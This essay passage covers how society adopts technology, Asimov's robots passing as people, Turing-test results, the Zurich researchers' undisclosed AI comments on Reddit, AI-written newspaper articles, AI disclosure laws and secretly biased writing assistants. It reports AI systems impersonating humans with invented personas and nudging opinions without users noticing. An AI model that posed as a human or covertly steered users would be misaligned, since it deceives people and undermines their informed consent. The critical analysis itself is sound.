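The obvious reply to Winner is that people can learn the terms of the contract only by living with the technology, and that small steps let them do so. Scholars of "domestication" describe this process in four phases: people acquire a device, find a place for it, fit it into their routines and let it become part of how they present themselves to others. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users of language models, draws on this theory, which treats adoption as a continuing adjustment between user and tool rather than a single decision. If that is right, anyone who insists on a full judgment in advance is asking for knowledge that nobody has yet.

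Using a tool in practice can reveal failures that testing missed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

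So real use exposed a fault that the tests had not, but everyday experience could reveal only part of it. Doctors notice false alerts because each one interrupts them. When the tool misses a case, there is no alert to notice, so somebody has to count the patients who had sepsis and check how many of them it flagged. People learn about visible failures as they gradually adopt a tool, but they need deliberate measurement to find the others. Patients suffer any harm these failures cause in the meantime.

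Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a broader reason to think that society has time to learn from each step before taking the next. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast society is transformed will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on progress in AI. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials will still take years unless people find better ways to run them.

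Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can give people valuable time to shape a technology, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which are safer than human drivers. Winner's metaphor makes it easy to forget that when a society stops to think about every step, people will sometimes die in crashes it could have prevented.

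Their argument is most convincing where an institution, such as a hospital or a drug regulator, stands between the machine and the people it affects. It is less convincing for a product that goes straight to someone's phone. Pew's figure for ChatGPT reached 44% in 2026, and no legislature or professional body had to change its procedures first. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly answer that a society full of chatbot users is not yet a transformed society, but those users are already forming habits that institutions will have to work around later. The Georges' plan similarly gets the company past a bottleneck, the ban on robots, with a product that nobody thinks worth stopping.

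People also learn less from experience if the tool keeps changing. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* cites research on journalists who have to keep refitting AI tools into their work because the tools' capacities change so often. A company can put a much stronger model behind the same name and icon, as if U.S. Robots could turn a customer's robot bird into a George overnight. A user's trust in the old model is then poor evidence about the new one.

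Mulgan is more optimistic, and uses cars as his example. Societies now govern them with rules on speed, driver skills, emissions, drinking and safety, and he expects the same to happen with robots. Such rules correct a great deal, but they barely address Winner's complaint about the car, because a speed limit does not bring back a town where people can walk to the shops. Learning by use is a good way to correct a technology's faults, but a much less effective way to change course once homes, jobs and habits depend on it.

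### When small steps amount to consent

Drug testing is also gradual, but the people who take part know what they are agreeing to. Researchers usually try a new drug on a few volunteers, then on larger groups, and a regulator decides whether the company may sell it. The volunteers know what the trial is for and can leave it, and the drug does not go on sale merely because people have got used to it. Small steps can therefore add up to consent if people know where the steps lead, can turn back, and have a set point for deciding whether to go ahead, but the robot birds are introduced without any of these conditions.

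A company can't foresee everything its technology will lead to, but it can tell people what it hopes to sell next and what would make it stop. U.S. Robots could have announced that the birds were meant to prepare the public for humanoid robots. The announcement might well have ruined the plan, and if so, people who accepted the birds had not agreed to the humanoid robots. This suggests testing any small step by asking whether it would still succeed if everyone knew its purpose.

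Being able to switch a technology off is not enough if people can no longer manage without it. In the first year, the company could recall its robot birds without much trouble. But if the robots later replaced the living birds that used to eat the pests, farmers could lose their crops after a recall. Similarly, an office can cancel its writing software at any time, but this will not help much if it has stopped hiring people who can write. Some people also become dependent sooner than others. *Technohybridism* reports that the use of AI in consumer complaints to a US agency settled at a modestly higher level in areas with less education. AI may help these writers to be heard, but it also makes them more dependent on the system than people who can write without it.

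Asking people to approve every update would only teach them to click "yes". It would be better to ask when a machine gains new authority, for example when an assistant that used to suggest purchases starts making them. For larger choices, Winner told Brien that he favored moratoriums on some research and careful tests of dangerous projects in enclosed settings. He also praised the Scandinavian countries for discussing technological change in public, with a wider range of groups than Americans find comfortable. Finding a body that people trust with such decisions would be hard in the United States. Pew found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Whoever decides must also be free to approve changes, or the procedure will merely defend the status quo, as Kapoor and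 colleagues object.

Honesty about the destination would not have been enough in Asimov's story. Even if Harriman had told the public everything he knew about the birds, he could not have warned them that two robots in storage would decide they were human, because he did not know it himself. Of the three conditions, the way back is therefore the one to protect first, because it still helps when the maker, like everyone else, is wrong about where the steps lead.

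## Machines taken for people

The two Georges considered themselves human, but they were visibly metal. Asimov had already written about the reverse case in "Evidence" (1946), in which a candidate for office looks like a man, behaves like a good one and may be a robot.

### The candidate nobody could test

Stephen Byerley, a district attorney, is running for mayor of a large American city. Francis Quinn, a politician on the other side, has noticed that nobody ever sees Byerley eat, drink or sleep. He suspects that a car accident crippled the real Byerley, who then built a robot in his own image to have the career he had lost. Quinn thinks the real Byerley is the old disabled teacher, known as John, who lives in the candidate's house. He takes this theory to U.S. Robots, which has a strong interest in disproving it because a rumor that a robot was running for office could ruin the company.

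Susan Calvin offers Byerley an apple, and he takes a bite. This doesn't prove he is human, because anyone able to build such a robot could give it a stomach. An X-ray would settle the question, but Byerley refuses on grounds of privacy. Quinn gets a court order to search Byerley's house, and the official who comes tries to X-ray him with a hidden device, but Byerley has shielded himself. Byerley also points out that the order describes the house as belonging to him. A robot cannot own property, so the court has already recognized him as a human being. Quinn would therefore have to prove that Byerley is a robot before he could have him examined as one.

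That leaves Byerley's conduct, which Calvin explains could prove that he is not a robot but never that he is one. If he breaks one of the Three Laws, he is not a robot. If he keeps all three, he may be a robot or simply a very good man, since decent people also avoid hurting others, respect proper authority and look after themselves.

At a public speech, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him, and Byerley punches him on the chin. The crowd concludes that Byerley is not a robot, because a robot cannot strike a human being and he has just struck one. He wins the election. The logic is valid, but nobody has checked that the heckler is human. People assume he is because he looks and sounds human, though they had refused to accept the same evidence about Byerley.

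Calvin tells Byerley afterward that a robot could hit a "man" who was only another robot, and that John could have built one. Byerley admits only that his staff spread the idea that he couldn't hit anyone, hoping somebody would provoke him in public. He never says what he is, and he later becomes World Co-ordinator. When he dies, he has his body destroyed, so nobody can check.

### The crowd in the shoe shop

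*The Caves of Steel* (1954) is set in a future New York, an enclosed city whose people resent robots for taking their jobs. In it, Baley, the detective of *The Naked Sun*, first works with R. Daneel Olivaw, whose makers built him to look like a particular man. The "R." stands for "robot", so only people who hear his full name can tell from it what he is.

In a shoe shop, customers refuse to let robot clerks serve them, and an angry crowd gathers. Daneel climbs onto a chair, draws a blaster and threatens to shoot. The crowd takes him for a human police officer and breaks up. He later tells Baley that the First Law would have stopped him from firing. If the crowd had known he was a robot, the bluff would have failed and people might have attacked him too.

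Daneel prevented a riot, and nobody was hurt. But the crowd was protesting against robots doing people's jobs, and a robot doing a police officer's job silenced it. Daneel's disguise kept anyone with a reasonable complaint about this from making it.

Baley knows that Daneel is a robot, but he later convinces himself that Daneel is a man and accuses him of being one. Daneel responds by opening his arm to show the machinery inside, a demonstration that Byerley's voters never get.

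### If the behavior is the same, why does it matter?

Calvin tells Byerley that a robot would make the best possible official, because the Laws would keep it from harming people and it would be free of corruption and prejudice. If Byerley governs well, a voter who objects to what he is made of seems to be judging him by outward form, and voters cannot examine the minds of human candidates either.

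One answer is accountability. Voters can remove a mayor, and a court can fine or imprison one, because a person made the decisions and suffers the penalty. If Byerley is a robot, the person most responsible for him is John, who was not on the ballot. Punishing the robot would achieve little, and nobody knows there is anyone else to question.

A widow who thought she was discussing her bereavement with another widow did not consent to confiding in a machine, however good its advice was.

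A machine's owner can also copy it. One person can argue with only a few people at a time, but a single operator can run thousands of accounts, all polite and well informed. Readers who see the same view everywhere reasonably infer that many people hold it, so the accounts can together give a false picture of public opinion even if each one behaves well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared such "counterfeit people" to counterfeit money, which does its damage by making people doubt real money.

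Finally, people want to know whose interests the other party serves. A human shop assistant who works on commission may still quietly advise a customer to wait for the sale. A sales chatbot will do this only if the company allows it or has failed to prevent it.

None of these answers shows that a human is always preferable. But Calvin's own argument rests on the Three Laws rather than on behavior. She trusts a robot mayor because she knows that the Laws are built into it and will still hold in situations nobody has seen yet. Without the Laws, she could infer much less from Byerley's good conduct about what he might do next. She therefore has a reason to care what he is, and so do the voters, who don't know what she knows.

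### How well machines pass

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this three-party test with undergraduates and paid online participants. Each judge chatted with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which one they thought was human.

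| System | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

Judges who could not tell the difference would pick the machine as the human half the time. The prompt told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and without those instructions it usually failed. Much of its ability to pass as human therefore came from the people who wrote the prompt, and anyone else running a chatbot can write one too.

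A score of 73% is odd, since a machine can hardly be more human than a person. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the logic of the test, no machine should score above 50%. The paper criticizes the design of earlier tests, including one by Jones and Bergen. In its own experiments, judges did better under richer conditions, such as longer conversations. The high score probably reflects what judges expected a person to sound like in a short chat. Each time judges picked GPT-4.5, they also mistook a real person for the machine. As machines get better at passing as human, more people may have to prove that they are human, as Byerley did.

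A five-minute conversation with a stranger is a fair test of whether a machine could pass as a person in a customer service chat or a comment thread, but a weak test of whether it could pass as somebody's colleague for a year. Companies have since released much stronger models. The judges also knew that one of the two was a machine, an advantage that most people lack.

### An experiment on Reddit

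Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there while posing as ordinary users. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts, in order to tailor the argument to them.

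The team's draft paper reported that the comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote them. The comparison was uneven because ordinary members write many of their replies quickly, whereas the team's system generated several candidates and chose the most promising. The invented biographies are a bigger problem, because readers treat a rape survivor's account as testimony. Users may therefore have awarded some of the deltas for false evidence rather than good arguments.

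The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators had not given permission. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, and that they could not have run a realistic test without keeping it secret.

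That defense is accurate but limited, and making it means conceding the main complaint. Members objected because they had come to argue with people and had become research subjects without being asked. A handful of researchers had also made themselves look like a crowd. Members evidently did not find the arguments bad, since they had awarded deltas to some of these comments.

### Bylines

A newspaper byline suggests that a person wrote the article. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged roughly 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers and in articles on topics such as weather and technology.

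The researchers then examined 200 of the flagged articles by hand. In 96.5% of cases the author did not disclose the use of AI, and in 94% the publisher did not. They also checked facts and found that flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain a claim that looked made up. AI may not account for all of that difference, because small papers use more AI and often have fewer editors. Detectors also make mistakes, and they cannot show whether a reporter who used AI checked the result carefully.

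At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text, and prominent public figures had signed many of them. Politicians have long signed columns that aides wrote, so readers may lose less than it first appears when AI writes one, as long as the politician stands behind it. A local news report is different because readers assume that someone attended the meeting it describes.

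Writers who use AI have a reason not to disclose it. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI. A writer who discloses therefore loses trust that a silent competitor keeps, which suggests that voluntary disclosure will remain rare.

### A law for robots to identify themselves

Science fiction writers proposed a legal remedy long before chatbots. In *The Path of Icarus* (1974), the Bulgarian writer Lyuben Dilov added a fourth law to Asimov's three, requiring robots to identify themselves as robots in all cases. In the novel, this law ends designers' expensive attempts to make robots as humanlike as possible. Another Bulgarian, Nikola Kesarovski, saw a gap in it. In his story "The Fifth Law of Robotics" (1983), a robot kills a man by hugging him because it does not know that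 it is a robot, so Kesarovski's law requires robots to know what they are. The two Georges would have broken Kesarovski's law, and they could have broken Dilov's without thinking they had done anything wrong.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar proposal for real machines in *Turing's Red Flag* (2016), named after a nineteenth-century British law that required someone to carry a red flag ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. Walsh wanted designers to make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else, and to have each system identify itself at the start of an interaction. The first requirement is more effective, because it still works for someone who joins late or misses the announcement. But the comparison can also be used against him, because Parliament later dropped the red flag requirement, which had become a burden on a useful technology.

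In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed four laws for the people who build and use the machines. One forbids AI from counterfeiting humanity, and another requires it always to indicate who created, controls and owns it. Under the latter, the voters would have learned about John, whereas Dilov's law would have revealed only that Byerley was a robot.

In January 2025, the management scholar Dariusz Jemielniak proposed a fourth law to add to Asimov's three in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which says that a robot or AI must not deceive a human by impersonating one. He was responding to AI-generated fraud and disinformation, and he also called for labels, technical standards and public education. His rule is narrower than Dilov's because it prohibits only deception and would not require an obvious robot to identify itself as one.

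A law inside a robot's brain binds only robots whose makers put it there, and a fraudster would leave it out. It could also conflict with the other laws. Calvin thinks a robot mayor would hide what it was because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had governed them, so the First Law would require the disguise. Legislators have avoided both problems by placing the duty to disclose on companies and other users, which can be fined.

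### The European rules

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. *Article 50*, the European Commission's official page on the Act's disclosure rules, sets out four duties. "Providers" develop a system or sell it under their own name, and "deployers" use one in their work.

| Who has the duty | What they must disclose | Main exceptions |
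|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | That the person is dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | That the output is artificial, through a mark that software can detect | Standard editing and minor changes |
| Deployers of systems that recognize emotions or sort people by biometric data | That the system is operating | None for ordinary businesses |
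| Deployers of deepfakes, or of AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | That AI generated or altered the content | Text with human review and someone editorially responsible; lighter rules for art and satire |

Each duty also has an exception for some law enforcement uses. People must get the information by their first interaction or exposure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article has applied since August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output. As of December 6, 2026, all four duties are in force.

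The exception for "obvious" cases could have become a large loophole. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission asks authorities to interpret the word narrowly and to consider what a reasonably well-informed and observant person would notice. That person may still notice more than a lonely or confused user would. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on interpretation.

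The exceptions would matter in both cases above. A European newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has properly reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and somebody takes legal responsibility for it. So the law would permit some of the nondisclosure that the newspaper study criticized, on the theory that readers need a responsible editor more than a label. That is sensible if the editor really reads the article, but readers can't tell whether the editor has.

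According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's examples of AI systems that must be identified as such include bots on social networks. But the duty applies only when the AI communicates with people directly, not through a human intermediary. A team like the one in Zurich, which had a person read each comment before posting it on Reddit, might argue that the rule doesn't apply to it. The Act also doesn't cover people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes. A platform that only hosts other people's AI content is not a deployer, though the Commission encourages it to preserve marks identifying the content as AI-generated.

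### California's rules

California passed its first bot law in 2018, and it became operative in July 2019. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* bars anyone from using a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity, if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote by deceiving the person about the content of the communication. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) adds that the law defines a "bot" as an online account that runs with essentially no human involvement, and that it exempts online platforms. The law would probably not cover the Zurich comments either, since the team was not selling anything or trying to influence an election. Nor would it cover Byerley, since he campaigned in person rather than online.

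The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot is human, its operator must clearly tell users that it is not. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this and give a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The law does not cover bots used only for customer service, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

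SB 1000 was one of several more bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, and it took effect on signing, according to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026). It extends the state's AI Transparency Act to smaller generative AI systems and relies more on disclosures embedded in the content than on visible ones. Platforms and journalists with the right software can detect embedded marks, but someone just looking at a picture will not see them.

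Two other new laws matter more for disguised machines, though neither yet imposes its main duties on December 6, 2026:

- AB 1609 covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose it where people are likely to be misled. They must also make a good-faith effort to connect a customer who asks to a human agent within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) sets no starting date, so the usual one, January 1, 2027, should apply. Only public prosecutors can enforce it.
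- SB 1119 forbids companion chatbots used by children from claiming to be human, and adds audits and default time limits. The June version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyzed, gave operators until July 1, 2027, to meet its main requirements.

AB 1609 is unusual among disclosure rules because a customer who learns that "Emma" is a chatbot can ask for a person and should get one fairly soon. Under most such rules, the customer can only continue with the chatbot or go without help.

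### After the label

Disclosure gives people the chance to leave a conversation, hold back a secret or ask for a human, but it has less effect on whether they are persuaded. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds.

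These were single messages that made general arguments. An AI label would weaken a comment that begins "as a rape survivor" much more, because readers could no longer believe it. Disclosure therefore has the most effect when being human is part of the evidence, as it is with testimony, friendship or a threat from a man with a blaster. If an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, readers may be just as persuaded, perhaps rightly, when they know a machine wrote it.

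A machine can also harm people when nobody has disguised it. SB 1119 is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he had received tips from ChatGPT before his death. A notice that ChatGPT was not human would not have addressed this, and the law requires much more than notices. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US law that makes operators of companion chatbots both assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits.

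The Commission states that the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI also does not cover systems that work only in the background, without direct contact with people. A chatbot that helps someone fill in a job application must disclose that it is an AI, but this rule does not require the same of the program that later ranks the application.

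## Do people notice AI in everyday products?

The rules on chatbots don't cover most programs that work in the background, so people usually have to notice those themselves. Noticing can mean three things. Someone buying a plane ticket may know, as a general fact, that airlines use software to set fares. She may know that the software is adjusting the fare on her screen right now. Or she may know what it changed, for example that it added $40 because she had looked at the same flight twice.

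Anyone can learn from the news that everyday products use AI, and it is easy to know no more than that. A person needs a label or some other sign to know that a program is acting on a particular screen. They also need to see what would have happened without the program to know what it changed, which a traveler looking at one fare can't do. Surveys mostly measure whether people know that AI is used in general, though their headlines often suggest more.

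### The Gallup survey

The polling company Gallup surveyed nearly 4,000 US adults between November 26 and December 4, 2024, together with Telescope, an organization that promotes responsible technology. Asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were not sure. Gallup also asked about six kinds of product: voice assistants, navigation apps, weather apps or websites, social media, streaming services and online shopping. In the past week, 99% had used at least one of them and 83% had used at least four. Maese concluded in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that nearly two-thirds of Americans (64%) don't realize they use AI.

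The 64% combines the 50% who said no with the 14% who were not sure. By Gallup's definition, someone who has just used Instagram and says "no" is mistaken. But for many apps, "not sure" is the most accurate answer an ordinary user can give, and people who chose it may understand that a product can contain AI without any visible sign of it.

The figure also depends on counting all six products as AI. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Weather apps and websites, the most widely used item at 87%, are a doubtful case. Forecasters have long relied mainly on physics-based models, and the European center's machine-learning model entered regular service only after the survey ended. Some apps already used machine learning by then, but a person who checked the forecast in November 2024 and denied using AI might have been right.

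Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are a fairer test, since few people would dispute that they are AI. Maese gives the share of each group that had used one, from which it is possible to work out a stricter figure:

| Answer to "have you used AI this week?" | Share of adults | Share of that group who had used a voice assistant | As a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 36% | 71% | about 26% |
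| No | 50% | 35% | about 18% |
| Not sure | 14% | 47% | about 7% |

About 18% of adults said they had not used AI in a week when they had used a voice assistant. That is tens of millions of people, but 18% is far below 64%. The share who were mistaken is probably between these figures, because social media feeds and streaming recommendations also rely on machine learning, and half of those who said "no" had used five or six of the listed products.

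Even these people may have noticed more than their answers suggest. A viewer may know that software picks the films on the home screen but not call that using AI. Conversely, someone who said "yes" may have been thinking only of ChatGPT and not know that any of the six products contains AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* overlooks these possibilities when it restates the result as only 36% of respondents realizing that "these products use AI". Gallup's general question did not ask about any particular product, so neither 36% nor 64% measures awareness of AI in the six products.

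### Pew's quiz

A quiz avoids part of the problem because it names the products. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023) reports on six multiple-choice questions put to 11,004 US adults in December 2022. One asked which of four customer service tools uses AI, and 65% correctly chose a chatbot. The wrong answers, listed in Pew's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, were a page of frequently asked questions, a feedback survey and a contact form.

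People did best on fitness trackers (68%) and worst on email spam filters (51%), although spam filters are among the oldest and most common uses of machine learning. Only 30% answered all six questions correctly, and 31% got two or fewer right. These scores probably overstate how often people notice AI, because the right answer was always on the screen and a guess had a one-in-four chance of being correct. Picking "chatbot" from a list is also much easier than realizing, halfway through a complaint about a late parcel, that you are talking to one.

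Pew also asked people how often they think they interact with AI. The share who said several times a day or more rose from 27% in December 2022 to 36% in February 2026, while the share who said less than several times a week fell from 44% to 34%. These answers depend on both how much AI people use and how much of it they recognize, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that people have become better at noticing AI. In the 2022 survey, 44% of those with top quiz scores said they interacted with AI several times a day, compared with 12% of those with low scores. High scorers spend more time online, which explains some of this gap, but they probably also count interactions with AI that low scorers miss.

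The meaning of "AI" has also changed. ChatGPT was two weeks old at the time of the quiz. In 2026, when Pew asked what came to mind first when people thought of AI, 29% named chatbots, while 3% named search engines and 2% each named social media and virtual assistants. Much of the increase since 2022 may therefore come from people using chatbots, which are hard to overlook. People may even have become less likely to think of a spam filter as AI, now that the term suggests chatbots.

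In 2026, 10% of adults told Pew they were not sure whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, even though Google, for example, labels its summaries. Only 4% of people with a thermostat were unsure whether theirs used AI, after Pew had explained what an AI thermostat does. Those who gave a firm answer may still have been wrong, since Pew could not inspect their thermostats.

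### What Facebook users did not know

Researchers have studied the program that chooses and ranks posts in Facebook's feed for more than a decade. In *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know the program existed. When a friend's posts stopped appearing, some blamed the friend. One participant rarely saw a woman's posts and had assumed the two of them were not very close.

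Eslami and colleagues then showed participants everything their friends had posted next to what Facebook had selected. This let people see what the program had changed, while a notice would only have told them that it was there. Many were surprised and angry at first, especially about missing posts from family and close friends, but by the end most were satisfied with Facebook's selection. Two to six months later, most were about as happy with their feeds as before, but they used the site more actively and felt more in control of it. People can evidently benefit from noticing a program even when they decide they don't object to it.

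Forty people cannot show how common this ignorance was. In another 2015 study, Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray found that most of the Facebook users they surveyed already doubted that they saw every post. Later surveys suggest that general knowledge has spread further than detailed knowledge:

- In 2018, 53% of US Facebook users told Pew that they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not.
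- In a Pew study published in 2019, 74% of Facebook users had not known that the site kept a list of their interests and traits for advertisers until Pew directed them to it.
- In Norway, Anne-Britt Gran, Peter Booth and Taina Bucher (2021) found that 61% of people reported little or no awareness of algorithms. Some of them may have known about ranked feeds without knowing the word.

People can understand how a feed works without knowing how it affects them. To measure those effects, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. This result is fairly reassuring, though it covers only one election, and no participant could have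 learned it from their own feed.

### Writing with a biased assistant

People can notice an AI without noticing its bias. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences. The assistant was based on the language model GPT-3, and the researchers had secretly set it to argue for one side. People with the assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. In a survey afterward, their own opinions also leaned toward the assistant's side. Most of them did not notice that it was biased.

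It remained unclear whether people's attitudes would shift as easily on questions they had thought about more. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two large preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. The topics included standardized testing in schools, the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking and genetically modified food. Again, participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and a majority were unaware of the bias. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*.

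Biased AI autocomplete shifted people's opinions by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. The shift occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text, so it can't be explained by people accepting suggestions out of laziness and then answering the survey to match. Reading new arguments doesn't fully explain it either, because the effect was weaker when the researchers presented similar suggestions as static text. Perhaps it matters that autocomplete suggestions arrive while a writer is still deciding what to say.

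The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterward, but neither warning prevented the shift, as Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* also reports. This fits the finding that AI labels on political messages do little to reduce their persuasiveness. Someone who knows that the assistant may be influencing them still can't tell how much to correct for it.

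The experiments have limits. The participants came from online pools. The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, so the effect may fade. They also made the assistant biased on purpose, and an ordinary writing tool may have a weaker or less consistent slant. Mor Naaman, the senior author, worries more about scale. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman said few people realize that chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way, and called it "the subtlest of manipulations". Friends, editors and newspapers also influence writers, but in different directions, while millions of people may use the same assistant.

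If users cannot detect the effect even after a warning, someone else has to look for it. A developer or regulator could do what these researchers did, giving an assistant to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves' opinions. This test would be cheap to run before releasing a writing tool to a hundred million people.

### New York's price label

For prices, New York has tried to tell people at the moment the machine acts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act on May 9, 2025, and it took effect on November 10, according to the National Law Review. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price must display this sentence with it:

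> THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA.

The law applies to any business operating in New York, online or off. Personal data means anything someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device, so a store that raises umbrella prices for everybody when it rains needs no label. The law exempts insurers, some financial institutions, discounts under an existing subscription, and the location data that ride-hailing companies use to calculate fares from distance and time. The label must also be clear and conspicuous, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. It must appear in the same medium as the price, at or near it, and at the same time, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

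Retailers sued before the law took effect. In the National Retail Federation's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), they argued that they use customers' data to help customers save money and that the state was forcing them to display a "misleading and ominous warning". They have a point, because a shopper who gets 20% off for past purchases would see the same warning as one who pays extra because an algorithm guessed that she is in a hurry. Both would learn that an algorithm affected the price, but not whether it raised or lowered it.

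Judge Jed Rakoff nevertheless dismissed the case in October 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025), a post on a law blog, reprints much of the reasoning. American courts are fairly strict about laws that restrict what businesses may say, but more lenient about laws that only make them disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Rakoff held that the label meets this test. He reasoned that it is accurate because the law requires it only when an algorithm has used personal data to set the price. He considered the retailers' fears about how shoppers would react speculative, and noted that stores can still add that their algorithms save people money. An appeals court had earlier upheld mandatory calorie counts on menus on similar grounds.

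The retailers appealed to the federal Second Circuit court in Manhattan. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed a brief supporting the law that February. MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law* quotes the state's argument that the label lets consumers "investigate and identify whether they are being charged fairly". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) lists the appeal as pending. The label is still required unless the court rules otherwise.

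In August 2026, the same court struck down another disclosure law, a New York City rule requiring delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the judges objected because the apps had to disclose information about their customers, not simply about their own services. That distinction should help the price label, because the label describes what the seller itself has done.

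Enforcement may be a bigger difficulty than the appeal. It depends on complaints to the state attorney general, and shoppers have little evidence on which to base one. ConsumerAffairs' *Algorithmic pricing law takes effect in New York* advises them that a business may be violating the law if they don't see the label, but the label would also be absent if the business charged everyone the same price.

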